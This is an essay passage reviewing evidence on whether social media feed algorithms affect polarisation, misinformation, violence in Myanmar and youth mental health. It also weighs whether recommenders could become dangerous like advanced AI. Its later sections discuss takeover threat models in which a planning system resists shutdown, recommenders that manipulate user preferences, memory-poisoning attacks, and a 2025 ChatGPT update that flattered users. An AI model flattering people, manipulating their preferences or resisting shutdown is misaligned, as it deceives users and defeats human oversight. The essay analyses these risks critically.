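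Facebook's ranking had more mixed effects, reducing untrustworthy content but increasing incivility compared with a newest-first feed. In the largest test of a feed algorithm around an election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a newest-first feed during the 2020 US election. These users saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but fewer posts containing insults or slurs on Facebook. According to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the share of untrustworthy content on Facebook rose by more than two-thirds, and uncivil content fell by almost half.

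### The dispute over Facebook's emergency changes

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) soon challenged the finding about untrustworthy content. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, they pointed out that Meta, which owns Facebook, made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its news feed around the election, intended to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. These changes altered the ordinary feed that Guess and colleagues were using for comparison, and the original paper did not report them.

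Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. In the original experiment, the algorithmic feed had 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. A rough calculation helps to show what is at stake. If the emergency changes caused the entire 24% drop, and if they had applied throughout the experiment, the normal algorithm would have shown

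0.591 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.78

times as much untrustworthy content as the chronological feed, or about 22% less. The algorithm's advantage would shrink by nearly half but would not disappear. This is only a guide, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and their periods don't match exactly. Bagchi and colleagues also note that a surge in election misinformation may have hidden part of the real drop.

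The criticism also matters for polarisation. If the changes made the ordinary feed less inflammatory, they would have narrowed the difference whose effects the experimenters hoped to measure. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* treats the episode as a sign of a wider problem, which is that academics depend on a company for their data and even their definitions.

Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) explains that Meta could refuse a proposed study only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and that the academics had the final say over what they wrote. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the studies rigorous but thought that Meta had shaped the agenda enough to reduce their independence. Courthouse News reports that he also told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers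 had not discussed them widely. So the repeated changes to the comparison group's treatment seem to be a bigger weakness than secrecy.

### Did the feeds change anyone's mind?

In 2020, Guess and colleagues tested a newest-first feed in an experiment covering about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users from 24 September to 23 December. Users given this feed spent substantially less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant change in affective polarisation, disagreement over issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes. The sample was large enough to detect a very small average change in affective polarisation, about 0.03 standard deviations.

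Two related experiments on Facebook gave similar results. In one, researchers removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months. These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about the news afterwards, but their polarisation did not change. In the other, researchers cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes chosen in advance. This is evidence against the "echo chamber" theory, which holds that people grow hostile because they hear only from their own side. Only about a fifth of American Facebook users got more than three-quarters of what they saw from like-minded sources.

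*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the similar fear that YouTube leads viewers step by step towards one-sided videos. Its four experiments, with nearly 9,000 participants, used a site that imitated YouTube and varied how partisan the recommendations were. The more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect. The result makes it unlikely that a single session does much to most people's politics, but participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, which is a poor test of a habit lasting years. An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), acknowledged practical limits to the size of effect that academic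 experiments can detect.

One experiment did change how people felt about the opposing party. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a browser extension that rearranged people's X feeds as they loaded; the work appeared in *Science* in 2025. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, among them hatred of the other party, support for political violence and refusal to cooperate across party lines. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. The study lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the feeds changed only in the last seven.

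In an experiment with 727 people, the researchers moved hostile posts far down the feeds of about half of them, chosen at random, which cut their exposure by 91% compared with the others. Their warmth towards the opposing party rose by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, the researchers raised exposure by 23%, and warmth fell by 2.5 degrees. Democrats and Republicans reacted alike. People also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling when they saw fewer hostile posts, and more when they saw more. Neither difference was significant in the survey afterwards.

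Both effects on warmth were uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Piccardi and colleagues compare the change to about three years of growth in American partisan hostility. The effect must level off over time, because at 2.1 degrees a week, a year of cleaner feeds would warm people by about 110 degrees on a scale that stops at 100. It may well fade once the feed returns to normal. An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain also warned against generalising from a study done in the heated months of an election, among people whose feeds were already full of politics.

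The experiment shows that hostile posts can make people more hostile. Because the researchers designed their own ranking, it doesn't show whether X's ranking makes people more hostile than a newest-first feed would. The researchers think X probably amplifies these posts, because political posts attract more engagement than other posts. However, the hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate political ones. Companies also have less of an excuse for leaving hostile posts where they are, because moving them had no statistically significant effect on time spent, likes or reshares, though a larger trial might still find a small reduction.

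### Turning the algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues noticed that the 2020 experiment could not show what happened when users first encountered the algorithm, because it took them off one that many had used for years. If the algorithm had already changed their views or led them to follow new accounts, removing it for three months might make no difference.

In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. Researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one or the other for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed, so the experiment could test switching in both directions. These are the changes after switching, in percentage points, compared with similar people who kept their old setting.

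| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans emphasise | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column is. An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction when the algorithm was switched on. Affective polarisation, party loyalty and wellbeing did not change in either case. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that party identity may take much longer to shift than opinions about the news.

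Nobody in this experiment went from the chronological feed to the algorithm and back again, so we can only infer from two other findings that the algorithm's effects persist after people switch back. People who had already been using the algorithm did not change their views when it was turned off, and people newly exposed to it began following conservative activists. If the newly exposed people had switched back, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Someone who turned the algorithm off would therefore still see much of what it had introduced.

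This is a plausible way for a feed to have a lasting influence, and it may explain why the 2020 experiment found nothing. But the asymmetry may instead reflect differences between the users, since those who had chosen the chronological feed were a minority who were somewhat older, more educated and keener on hard news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and still found the asymmetry, but they accept that these users might differ in ways nobody measured, such as a desire for control. A stronger test would turn the algorithm on for people who had avoided it, turn it off after some weeks, and survey them again a year later.

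A change of opinion is not necessarily a harm, either. A liberal may regret that X moved people to the right, while a conservative may be pleased. The troubling part is that a private company's ranking can move political opinion at all without users knowing which posts it has promoted. That gives the owner power, whichever way the owner uses it. But the experiment is evidence only that the feed influences particular views, not that it makes supporters of different parties hate each other more.

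The difference in what was tested explains the apparent conflict with Piccardi and colleagues. They removed nine-tenths of the most hostile political posts, a much sharper change than replacing one of X's feeds with the other, because a chronological feed still carries insults from the accounts people follow. Hostile content may well worsen hostility even if ranking accounts for only a small part of that effect.

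Experiments that remove the whole platform point the same way, though less clearly than people often claim. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. That result relied heavily on a question about how often people had recently seen news explaining each party's point of view, and the study's two measures of affective polarisation did not change significantly. Before the 2020 election, researchers randomised about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users in a study of six-week deactivation. Leaving Facebook seemed to lower support for Trump slightly, but the effect did not meet the standard of proof the team had set in advance. Neither experiment isolated the effect of ranking.

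### What a few weeks cannot show about a society

These results don't settle how feeds have affected whole countries since the 2010s. The leaders of the Meta project acknowledge this in the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, where they say that changing the algorithm for a few months is unlikely to change attitudes, but that they don't know why. The change may have been too short, the platforms may already have shaped people's attitudes, or people may get too much of their information elsewhere.

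A short trial could miss a large long-term effect. Affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or roughly 0.026 a year. Suppose, unrealistically, that feeds caused the whole rise, and that leaving one prevents only the polarisation it would have added during the absence. The 2020 experiment surveyed people about six weeks in, on average. Six weeks of the trend amounts to 0.003 standard deviations, a tenth of the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect. On these assumptions, we should expect a null result even though feeds caused the whole rise.

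That does not mean feeds are probably to blame for polarisation. American polarisation began rising decades before ranked feeds existed. Between 1996 and 2012 it rose most among the groups least likely to use the internet, and other rich countries with the same platforms show no consistent trend. Feeds could have added to hostility in recent years without being its main cause. Neil Malhotra, a researcher on the 2020 project, says in Stanford Graduate School of Business's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* that people who find a feed dull may turn to cable television or other websites, where they could also find misinformation or polarising content.

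A deeper difficulty, which Narayanan raised about the platforms' own tests, is that harm to a whole society also reaches the comparison group. Suppose politicians and newspapers learn to write angrier posts because the ranking spreads angry posts further. Someone switched back to a newest-first feed will still read those posts, hear about them from friends and be governed by the politicians who wrote them. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) develops the same objection, arguing that randomised trials are badly suited to studying society-wide outcomes such as polarisation and that researchers have been too quick to treat small effects as ruling out large harms.

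Shared effects are hard to study but not impossible. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which people's clicks alter the ranking and the altered ranking influences later clicks. The researchers also tested this on hundreds of people, updating the rankings as participants responded, and concluded that rewarding engagement and personalising the results amplify extremism. This approach includes a feedback loop that a static comparison of two feeds leaves out, but it studies a small, artificial society, and the loop's strength in a real one remains unknown. A better design might give different rankings to entire towns or networks of friends, so that people in each group mostly meet others with the same feed. That would need a platform's help, given voluntarily or required by law.

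The summary in NYU CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) notes that real-world tests of platform features usually require a company's cooperation, which companies rarely give. Gauthier and Piccardi and their colleagues showed that researchers can do some things without it, and Joshua Tucker and Jenny Allen wrote about the Piccardi experiment in *Science*. But a browser extension can only rearrange what a platform delivers to one person's computer, and can't change what millions of other people see or write.

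Results also go out of date. The 2020 experiment tested algorithms that Meta has since changed many times, and the one on X covered a single summer under a new owner. Almost all the participants in these field experiments were American adults with firm political loyalties and many other sources of news, so the results are a poor basis for conclusions about countries where one platform dominates public life and institutions are weak.

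### Myanmar

The gravest harm anyone has attributed to a feed is the violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. In August 2017 the country's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against them, and more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. Soldiers and nationalists had been spreading hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook for years.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people seeking to spread hate, in a country where most users regarded it as the internet itself. The mission called the company's response slow and ineffective. It did not try to estimate how much Facebook's ranking of posts had contributed, but it called for an independent and thorough examination of how far posts and messages on Facebook had led to discrimination and violence.

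Amnesty International went further in *The Social Atrocity* (2022). Drawing partly on the documents that Frances Haugen leaked, it argued that Meta's algorithms had actively promoted hatred of the Rohingya, that the company had also failed to remove hateful posts, and that it had contributed substantially to the abuses the Rohingya suffered. In 2018, after commissioning an outside assessment of its effect on human rights in Myanmar, Facebook had conceded that it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. It did not concede that its ranking had caused the violence.

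The difference matters because the army could have spread propaganda through a newest-first feed too, since a false story posted on a popular page would still have reached that page's followers. Ranking could have made things worse by showing the story to people who did not follow the page and by promoting the most inflammatory versions. Amnesty gives good reasons to think this happened, since Facebook's own staff knew that engagement favoured divisive posts. But we can't observe what would have happened in Myanmar with a different feed, and nobody has credibly estimated how many deaths that would have prevented.

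Holding a company responsible for its part in an atrocity shouldn't require evidence from a randomised trial. Courts and historians routinely judge single events from documents and testimony about what people knew and did. That kind of evidence strongly supports the claim that Facebook helped the perpetrators, but the evidence that its ranking was decisive is much weaker. Myanmar's army planned and carried out the killing, and it had persecuted the Rohingya long before Facebook arrived.

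### Young people's mental health

The other serious accusation is that feeds harm children and teenagers. Causation is even harder to establish here because the dispute is often about phones or social media in general rather than feeds. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that smartphones and social media were a major cause of the rise in adolescent anxiety and depression since the early 2010s. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, replied in a review for *Nature* that researchers had looked for large effects and mostly found small or mixed ones. She also warned that teenagers may use social media more because they are already unhappy.

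Sceptics can cite Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, who in 2019 analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. This is reassuring about the average teenager, but a small average association can conceal serious harm to a minority. If a feed repeatedly showed extreme diets to one girl in a thousand and made her dangerously ill, the average for all thousand would barely change. The finding is also a correlation, so it could understate or overstate the effect of taking the technology away.

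Haidt's case has the advantage of trying to explain a change across a whole generation. A teenager who gives up social media may become lonelier if all her friends stay on it, so an experiment on individuals could miss a benefit that would appear if everyone left together. The experiments on polarisation have the same problem. Much of Haidt's argument therefore rests on trends over time, and many other things in young people's lives changed over the same years.

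How much harm the ranking itself causes is even less clear. Common Sense Media's *Recommendation Systems in Social Media*, an assessment by an organisation that campaigns on children's use of media, cites recommendations that promoted a "corpse bride" diet of 300 calories a day to girls. That harm can be traced to a particular recommendation, and companies have good reason to prevent it even if it is rare. But the organisation describes the wider research on wellbeing as conflicting, with some studies finding more life satisfaction and others worse mental health. Of the large ranking experiments described above, only the one on X reports wellbeing, and it found no effect. Its participants were about 50 years old on average, so it provides almost no evidence about teenagers.

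Lawsuits and regulation have moved faster than this research. In October 2023 more than thirty American states jointly sued Meta, accusing it of designing Facebook and Instagram to keep children using them compulsively. Their complaint covers notifications, endless scrolling and displays of likes as well as recommendations. A court can find a company liable for such a design, or for misleading parents about it, without deciding how much harm the recommendations caused or how common that harm is.

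Since December 2025, Australia has required major social media platforms to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. Because the rule applies to a whole age group at once, researchers could use it to detect shared effects that trials on individuals miss, if enough teenagers comply and there is a fair comparison. But they would be measuring the effect of losing the accounts. To learn how the ranking affects young people, researchers would have to change the feed while letting them keep their accounts.

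## Could a recommender system be dangerous in the way advanced AI might be?

In Myanmar, and in the disputes over polarisation and teenagers, people do most of the damage, and the feed at worst makes them more likely to do it. Some people who worry about advanced AI have gone further and claimed that the software itself might be dangerous. The mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang argued this in *Are social media algorithms an existential risk?*, the forum thread that Grimes started in 2020.

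Hoang began from what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. The usual illustration is an AI built to make paperclips that turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people, simply because they are made of usable material. A trivial goal therefore doesn't make a system safe, whether that goal is making paperclips or keeping people watching videos.

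He argued that recommenders were the most sophisticated maximisers of the day because companies had put far more money and computing power into them than OpenAI had put into GPT-3, its new language model. Given the profits involved, recommenders might well stay ahead. He thought it was inconsistent to fear artificial general intelligence but see no way for a feed to be dangerous.

The claim about money is out of date, since the largest investments in AI now go to general-purpose language models and to agents, programs that use such models to carry out long tasks. This doesn't determine whether the rest of the argument works.

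A participant called Linch objected that a general intelligence must be at least as worrying as a recommender, since it could do whatever a recommender can. Hoang then reworded his comment, explaining that he meant people should not judge an algorithm's capability by the simplicity of its task.

That is correct, but it only removes one reason for feeling safe. Under the orthogonality thesis, a very capable system can have a silly goal, but the thesis gives no reason to think that a well-funded system with a silly goal is very capable. The best chess programs beat every human player, yet nobody expects one to take over a power station to win more games, because it represents nothing beyond the board. Hoang's argument requires recommenders to be capable outside their task as well. Money and computing power show how hard people have tried to make a system good at its task, and are poor evidence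 of that wider capability.

### Four worrying features

Another participant in the thread, ofer, listed four features that make feed algorithms more worrying than most uses of AI. Very few organizations are likely to have the best systems, because hardly anyone can invest on Facebook's scale. The algorithms can choose from a vast range of actions. The company has a reason to look far ahead, and early failures or attempts at deception may be very hard to detect, especially if the company isn't looking for them. In ofer's view, these features together make it less likely that the relevant people would see an alarming small-scale failure before some AI systems posed an existential risk.

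The range of actions really is enormous. If a system picks and orders ten posts from 500 candidates, it has

500 × 499 × … × 491 ≈ 9 × 10²⁶

possible feeds for one user at one moment, and Facebook had about 3 billion users. But most of those feeds would have almost the same effect, and each can affect the world only through what somebody does after reading it. The number of moves available to a system is a bad guide to what it can achieve with them.

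In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Engineers influence how far ahead it looks by choosing a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. If the factor is 0.9 per recommendation, a click 100 recommendations from now is worth 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003 of a click now. If it is 0.999, the later click is worth about 0.90. The second system can increase its total reward by giving up a click today for several next week, perhaps even by changing what the user wants. A company has a reason to prefer the second system because it would like its users to stay for years. However, a company's long-term interest does not by itself make its software look far ahead. The basic Facebook formula described earlier, for example, adds up the chances of immediate reactions.

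The difficulty of spotting failures seems the best supported of the four. A feed that slowly did harm would look much like a normal feed on any given day, and even with Meta's help, the researchers who studied the 2020 election could not determine what years of ranking had done. This makes the absence of visible disasters less reassuring, though it is not evidence that one is coming.

A commenter in an online discussion made a similar argument, saying that social media companies' incentive to spend billions on systems that keep people on their platforms was an obvious reason for concern. Rohin Shah, who researches AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, replied that this was enough to raise the hypothesis but not enough to conclude that it was likely to be a real problem. He added that the data he had seen did not favour the hypothesis.

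### Does a feed make plans?

Shah's main objection is that the alignment problem centers on AI that acts deliberately and makes plans in unfamiliar situations, and he thought recommenders did neither. A ranker that promotes angry posts because they have attracted comments is repeating what worked. That can do harm, but it is a different danger from a system that finds a new way to reach its goal when the old one fails.

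Ivan Vendrov considered this the crux. In the comments on the post by Vendrov and Nixon, he answered that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, then a small but growing share, could definitely produce complex new sequences of actions towards an objective. He added that they constantly faced new situations because the world kept changing, whereas alignment researchers mostly worked with toy environments. Shah asked how Vendrov knew, since most systems trained by reinforcement learning seemed to him better described as repeating what had worked. He saw possible exceptions among the very largest, such as AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, and the programs that learned the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II.

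Vendrov was right that such systems would spread. According to *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026), an account of work at YouTube, the site now uses a reinforcement learning model to rank videos on its watch page. But this does not answer Shah's question, since a long and successful sequence of recommendations could come from planning or from a large stock of habits. A better test would be to block the sequences that had worked before and see whether the system found a different route to the same result without retraining. Vendrov offered no evidence of that sort, and the burden of proof seems to be on him, because habits are the simpler explanation and account well for the familiar examples of clickbait and outrage.

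### What it would take to cause extinction

Even if a recommender could plan, extinction would be an odd result of maximising engagement, because the system depends on people to click, whereas a paperclip maker has no use for them. Users would become dispensable only if the recommender produced the clicks itself, with fake accounts or by tampering with the records.

To be dangerous in that way, a recommender system would need a model of the world good enough to connect events far outside the app with the number it maximises. It would also need a way to act other than ordering items, and it would have to prevent its engineers from switching it off once they noticed something wrong. People who fear general AI expect a capable planner to resist shutdown whatever its goal is, because it can achieve very little once it is off.

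Recommenders have probably moved furthest on the first requirement, because companies have begun to build them out of language models. *OneRec-Think* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The team started with a general language model with eight billion parameters and added 24,576 new "words", which combine to identify videos. They also kept training it on ordinary text so that it would keep its command of language. The model writes out an explanation of what a user seems to like and then names a video. Unlike a conventional ranker, it has presumably learned something about viruses and power stations from the text it was trained on.

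Kuaishou uses this knowledge for a narrow purpose. In the last stage of training, the model is rewarded according to how closely the best of several guesses matches the item the user chose next. That reward does not favour plans whose benefits would come a month later. The large model reasons offline and settles the first part of a video's code, and a faster model completes the code when the user opens the app. In a week-long test on 1.29% of traffic, the system raised time spent in the app by 0.159%, which counts as a substantial gain in this industry. *TGR* (2026) describes another industrial recommender that reasons only offline. Its ranking model still gives each item a score, much as older rankers do.

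The second requirement, a means of acting beyond ordering items, is also now partly within reach. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another Kuaishou system, which makes new video advertisements to suit the tastes it predicts. One model turns the predicted tastes into shot-by-shot instructions. Three agents, all the same language model with different prompts, then plan the pictures, sound and effects, and call on other software to produce them. In the paper's example, a woman aged 25 to 34 interested in baby care gets an advertisement made for interests like hers.

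In tests on a platform with more than 400 million daily users, the system brought in up to 1.87% more advertising revenue than a strong recommender that could only choose among existing videos. Its main reward combines user feedback, such as clicks and purchases, with another model's predictions of engagement. "Interest alignment" is only a constraint that requires the video to match the user's predicted tastes, whether or not the user would on reflection be glad to have seen it.

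A system that can make its own material is no longer limited to what people have already posted, and it might eventually become much better at persuasion. But the agents' planning covers only a single video. They can generate clips, speech, music and effects, and revise their work at most twice. They have no evident way to spend money, write to a laboratory or copy themselves to another computer.

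Researchers are proposing more ambitious recommenders. *The Future is Agentic* (2025) defines an agent by its ability to plan, remember, use outside tools, and repeatedly break down a goal, check its progress and change its approach. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey, describes a shift from passive ranking to recommenders of this kind. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an attacker who plants false information in such a system's memory could distort its recommendations long afterwards. A shopping assistant with a memory and a means of payment would come closer than any feed to the kind of danger advanced AI might pose. It would also be a general language model applied to shopping, so anyone who fears it has good reason to fear the same model in other jobs.

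Something similar applies to the agents that now help to build feeds. YouTube has let language-model agents propose changes to its ranker, try them on stored data and test the best ones on users. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* reports that, on a metric for YouTube as a whole, the agents' improvements were on average better than 64% of the changes people had launched by the traditional method in the previous six months. *AutoLR* (2026) describes a comparable agent at Meta that runs ranking experiments over days or weeks, and distinguishes agents that engineer a ranker from language models that do the recommending. So far the engineering is fairly routine. *AutoRSE* (2026) finds that such agents improve performance but rarely improve the core recommendation algorithm.

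In this arrangement, the engineering agent does the planning and has the tools, and the ranker is what it works on. If such an agent caused a catastrophe, it would be because of what general agents can do, and the same thing might equally have happened while the agent was improving a search engine or a bank's software. Linch's reply to Hoang fits the systems of 2026 better than those of 2020. Feeds in particular are still a concern because agents can pursue a business metric faster than people can, with less human attention to each change.

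These systems have no obvious way to prevent themselves from being switched off. A Kuaishou recommender only produces explanations and codes for videos, and the advertising agents only produce plans for videos. Any resistance has come from the companies, for commercial reasons, as when Facebook settled for its weaker model for suppressing objectionable posts. Such resistance is a serious obstacle to fixing feeds, but a law or a change of management could overcome it.

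### Practice for aligning advanced AI

Vendrov and Nixon saw the main link between feeds and AI risk as indirect. They argued that aligning recommenders with what users value would be good practice for aligning far more capable systems, because the two tasks share several problems. In both, the system has to make the most of the limited amount of careful feedback people can supply. Both kinds of system need to interpret goals expressed in ordinary language and explain their choices. They must also withstand attack, and feeds already face intelligence agencies and marketing firms with far greater resources than any in-house team of testers.

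Because feeds have billions of users, bad ideas would fail quickly and researchers would develop better judgement. Vendrov and Nixon also expected early successes to attract money, since companies would adopt aligned recommenders once someone had shown they were practical and profitable.

Shah thought that anyone whose real aim was to make advanced AI safe should do whatever seemed best for that, and he did not expect it to be work on recommenders. His point about planning also applies here. If the hard part of alignment is controlling a system that makes plans, researchers won't get to practise it on a system that makes none.

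An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender raised a more practical difficulty in the comments. The engineer did not know what alignment would mean for the system or how to measure it, and was certain only that people preferred its suggestions to random ones. This is a problem for a plan that relies on quick feedback, which is useless without something to measure. But it also supports Vendrov and Nixon to some extent, since there is no agreed measure of alignment for advanced AI either, and a film service is a much safer place to look for one.

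Later developments have only partly borne them out. They were right that human feedback and ordinary language would matter a great deal, as both became central to training chatbots. However, the main methods for learning from feedback grew out of experiments with games, simulated robots and written summaries, and drew little on work with feeds. In the Kuaishou work, Liu and colleagues instead applied techniques from language models to a feed. They used a ready-made language model, step-by-step written reasoning and a reinforcement learning method from language-model research to increase viewing. These techniques are for making systems more capable, so they are weak evidence about whether alignment techniques would transfer from feeds to general AI.

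Chatbots have at least run into a problem that feeds had first. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and partly blamed a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. YouTube's experience with clickbait had already shown the risk of rewarding immediate approval. This supports the idea that the two fields share problems, though OpenAI seems to have discovered this one through its own product.

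There is less evidence of the expected surge of investment in aligned recommenders. Facebook backed away from its stronger model, which suggests that alignment can reduce usage, and Cheng and colleagues still made clicks and purchases the primary goal in 2026.

Vendrov and Nixon conceded that improving feeds might create new dangers. If people came to trust feeds as helpful and transparent, they might hand more decisions to AI in general, and the methods used to improve the feeds might fail on more capable systems. This false confidence could leave the world worse off than if nobody had improved the feeds. The risk depends on the public first coming to trust feeds, which has not happened. Dozens of American states are suing Meta, and Australia has barred children from holding social media accounts.

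Their other main concern, dual use, has better support. They warned that a system able to turn anger down could also turn it up. The 2024 experiment on X showed how easily this can happen, since researchers used the same tool for finding hostile posts both to warm and to cool people's feelings towards the opposing party. A company or government that controlled the whole platform could make the same choice for every user.

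A well-meant filter can go wrong if it treats every strong emotion as a fault. Vendrov and Nixon gave two counterexamples, anger at genocide and anger at the failure to prepare for Hurricane Katrina. In Myanmar, a feed that suppressed all angry posts might have slowed the incitement against the Rohingya but also hidden posts from people trying to tell the world about the killings.

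## Could feeds make another catastrophe more likely?

A feed that can't end civilisation by itself might still make it more likely that something else will. Harris's argument takes this form and relies only on Ord's idea of a risk factor. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) developed the idea in an academic position paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. They argue that AI systems already in use can raise existential risk even if nobody ever builds a general intelligence. They discuss feeds alongside other systems, including surveillance and software for cyber attacks.

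The paper argues that ranking posts for advertising revenue spreads falsehood and anger and deepens political divisions. People then find it harder to learn what is true and to decide things together. On this account, humanity gets worse at handling dangers whose outcome depends partly on how the public behaves, such as pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

The paper also has a diagram of these connections. Two arrows lead to social media, one for side effects such as filter bubbles and one for deliberate disinformation. Other arrows lead from social media to biological risk, environmental risk and a box of general factors such as poor political decision-making. No arrow leads directly from social media to nuclear weapons. In the diagram, nuclear risk comes from tension between states, so an argument connecting it to feeds would have to come from another source.

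The arrows have no numbers to show how strong each influence is. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest, with heavy caveats, that an influence may matter more if it acts on more risks, and relations between states act on the most. But one strong connection can easily matter more than five weak ones. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also say that they don't aim to weigh AI's benefits against its harms. That is reasonable for a first paper, but it leaves open the main question about feeds, which is whether they help more than they hurt. The same feed can carry a hoax about a vaccine and the address of the nearest clinic. If the benefits were greater, the feed would be a security factor, however many harmful effects it also had.

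Each path from a feed to a catastrophe requires several steps in sequence. Researchers have measured some of these steps. Others are plausible because there is a known mechanism or a historical precedent, and the rest are conjecture.

### How a false post might start a nuclear war

*Three Tweets to Midnight* (Hoover Institution, 2020) is a book of essays about social media and nuclear crises. In its opening chapter, *Retweets to Midnight*, Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas (2020) imagine the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 with modern media. Independent investigators spot the Soviet missiles in satellite pictures and publish them before President Kennedy is ready to speak. Officials who want to invade Cuba leak the plan he has rejected. The public is alarmed, and Kennedy may lose the days he actually had to deliberate in private, along with the freedom to choose which of Khrushchev's letters to answer.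 Most of the trouble in this scenario comes from satellites and leaks, so replacing recommender systems with newest-first feeds would not remove it.

Jablanski and colleagues' general argument is that false or inflammatory posts spread, the public demands action, leaders misjudge the enemy and the crisis escalates. This would undermine crisis stability. In another chapter, Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr (2020) say the term has traditionally meant that neither side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. Jablanski and colleagues concede that the causal mechanisms need more study.

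The nearest thing to a test was the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025. On 22 April, gunmen had killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India launched strikes across the border. The two countries exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire until a ceasefire on the evening of 10 May. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) describes the conflict as their most severe military confrontation since 1971, and *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025) reports that it produced unprecedented levels of false information.

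### What spread in May 2025

In *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, Khan, Raj and Khan (2025) collected 1,200 posts by searching for keywords that fact-checkers had already connected with false claims. Of the 437 posts they examined on X, 179 came from verified accounts. Only 73 of the 437, or one in six, carried a Community Note, a correction written by other users. An AI-generated picture of a stadium in ruins in the Pakistani city of Rawalpindi got 9.6 million views without a note. Old footage of Gaza and clips from video games also passed for scenes of the fighting. *Missiles and misinformation*, a report by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, found that one false claim about the destruction of Karachi's port got 2 million views in a week.

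These counts leave little doubt that false posts reached a great many people, but they don't show how much the ranking contributed. Khan and colleagues searched for false posts, so we can't use their sample to estimate what share of a typical feed was false, and they did not compare X's feed with a newest-first one. Ranking by engagement plausibly helped the posts spread, since they were exciting and X's algorithm favoured angry posts in calmer times. But some of the accounts had hundreds of thousands of followers and would have reached a large audience anyway.

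Television makes it even harder to isolate the role of feeds. Several Indian channels falsely reported that Pakistan's army chief was under arrest, or that Indian forces had taken Islamabad. An Indian government minister shared a report that passed off a picture of a 2023 naval drill as an attack on Karachi. In Tech Policy Press' *The Information Crisis That Brought India and Pakistan to the Brink*, a contributor from the organisation behind the 1,200-post study writes that newsrooms became "amplifiers rather than filters". Journalists picked up claims from social media, broadcast them and then posted the broadcasts online. A viewer who believed that Islamabad had fallen might have got the idea from television or social media, and a "breaking news" banner on a familiar channel probably made it easier to believe.

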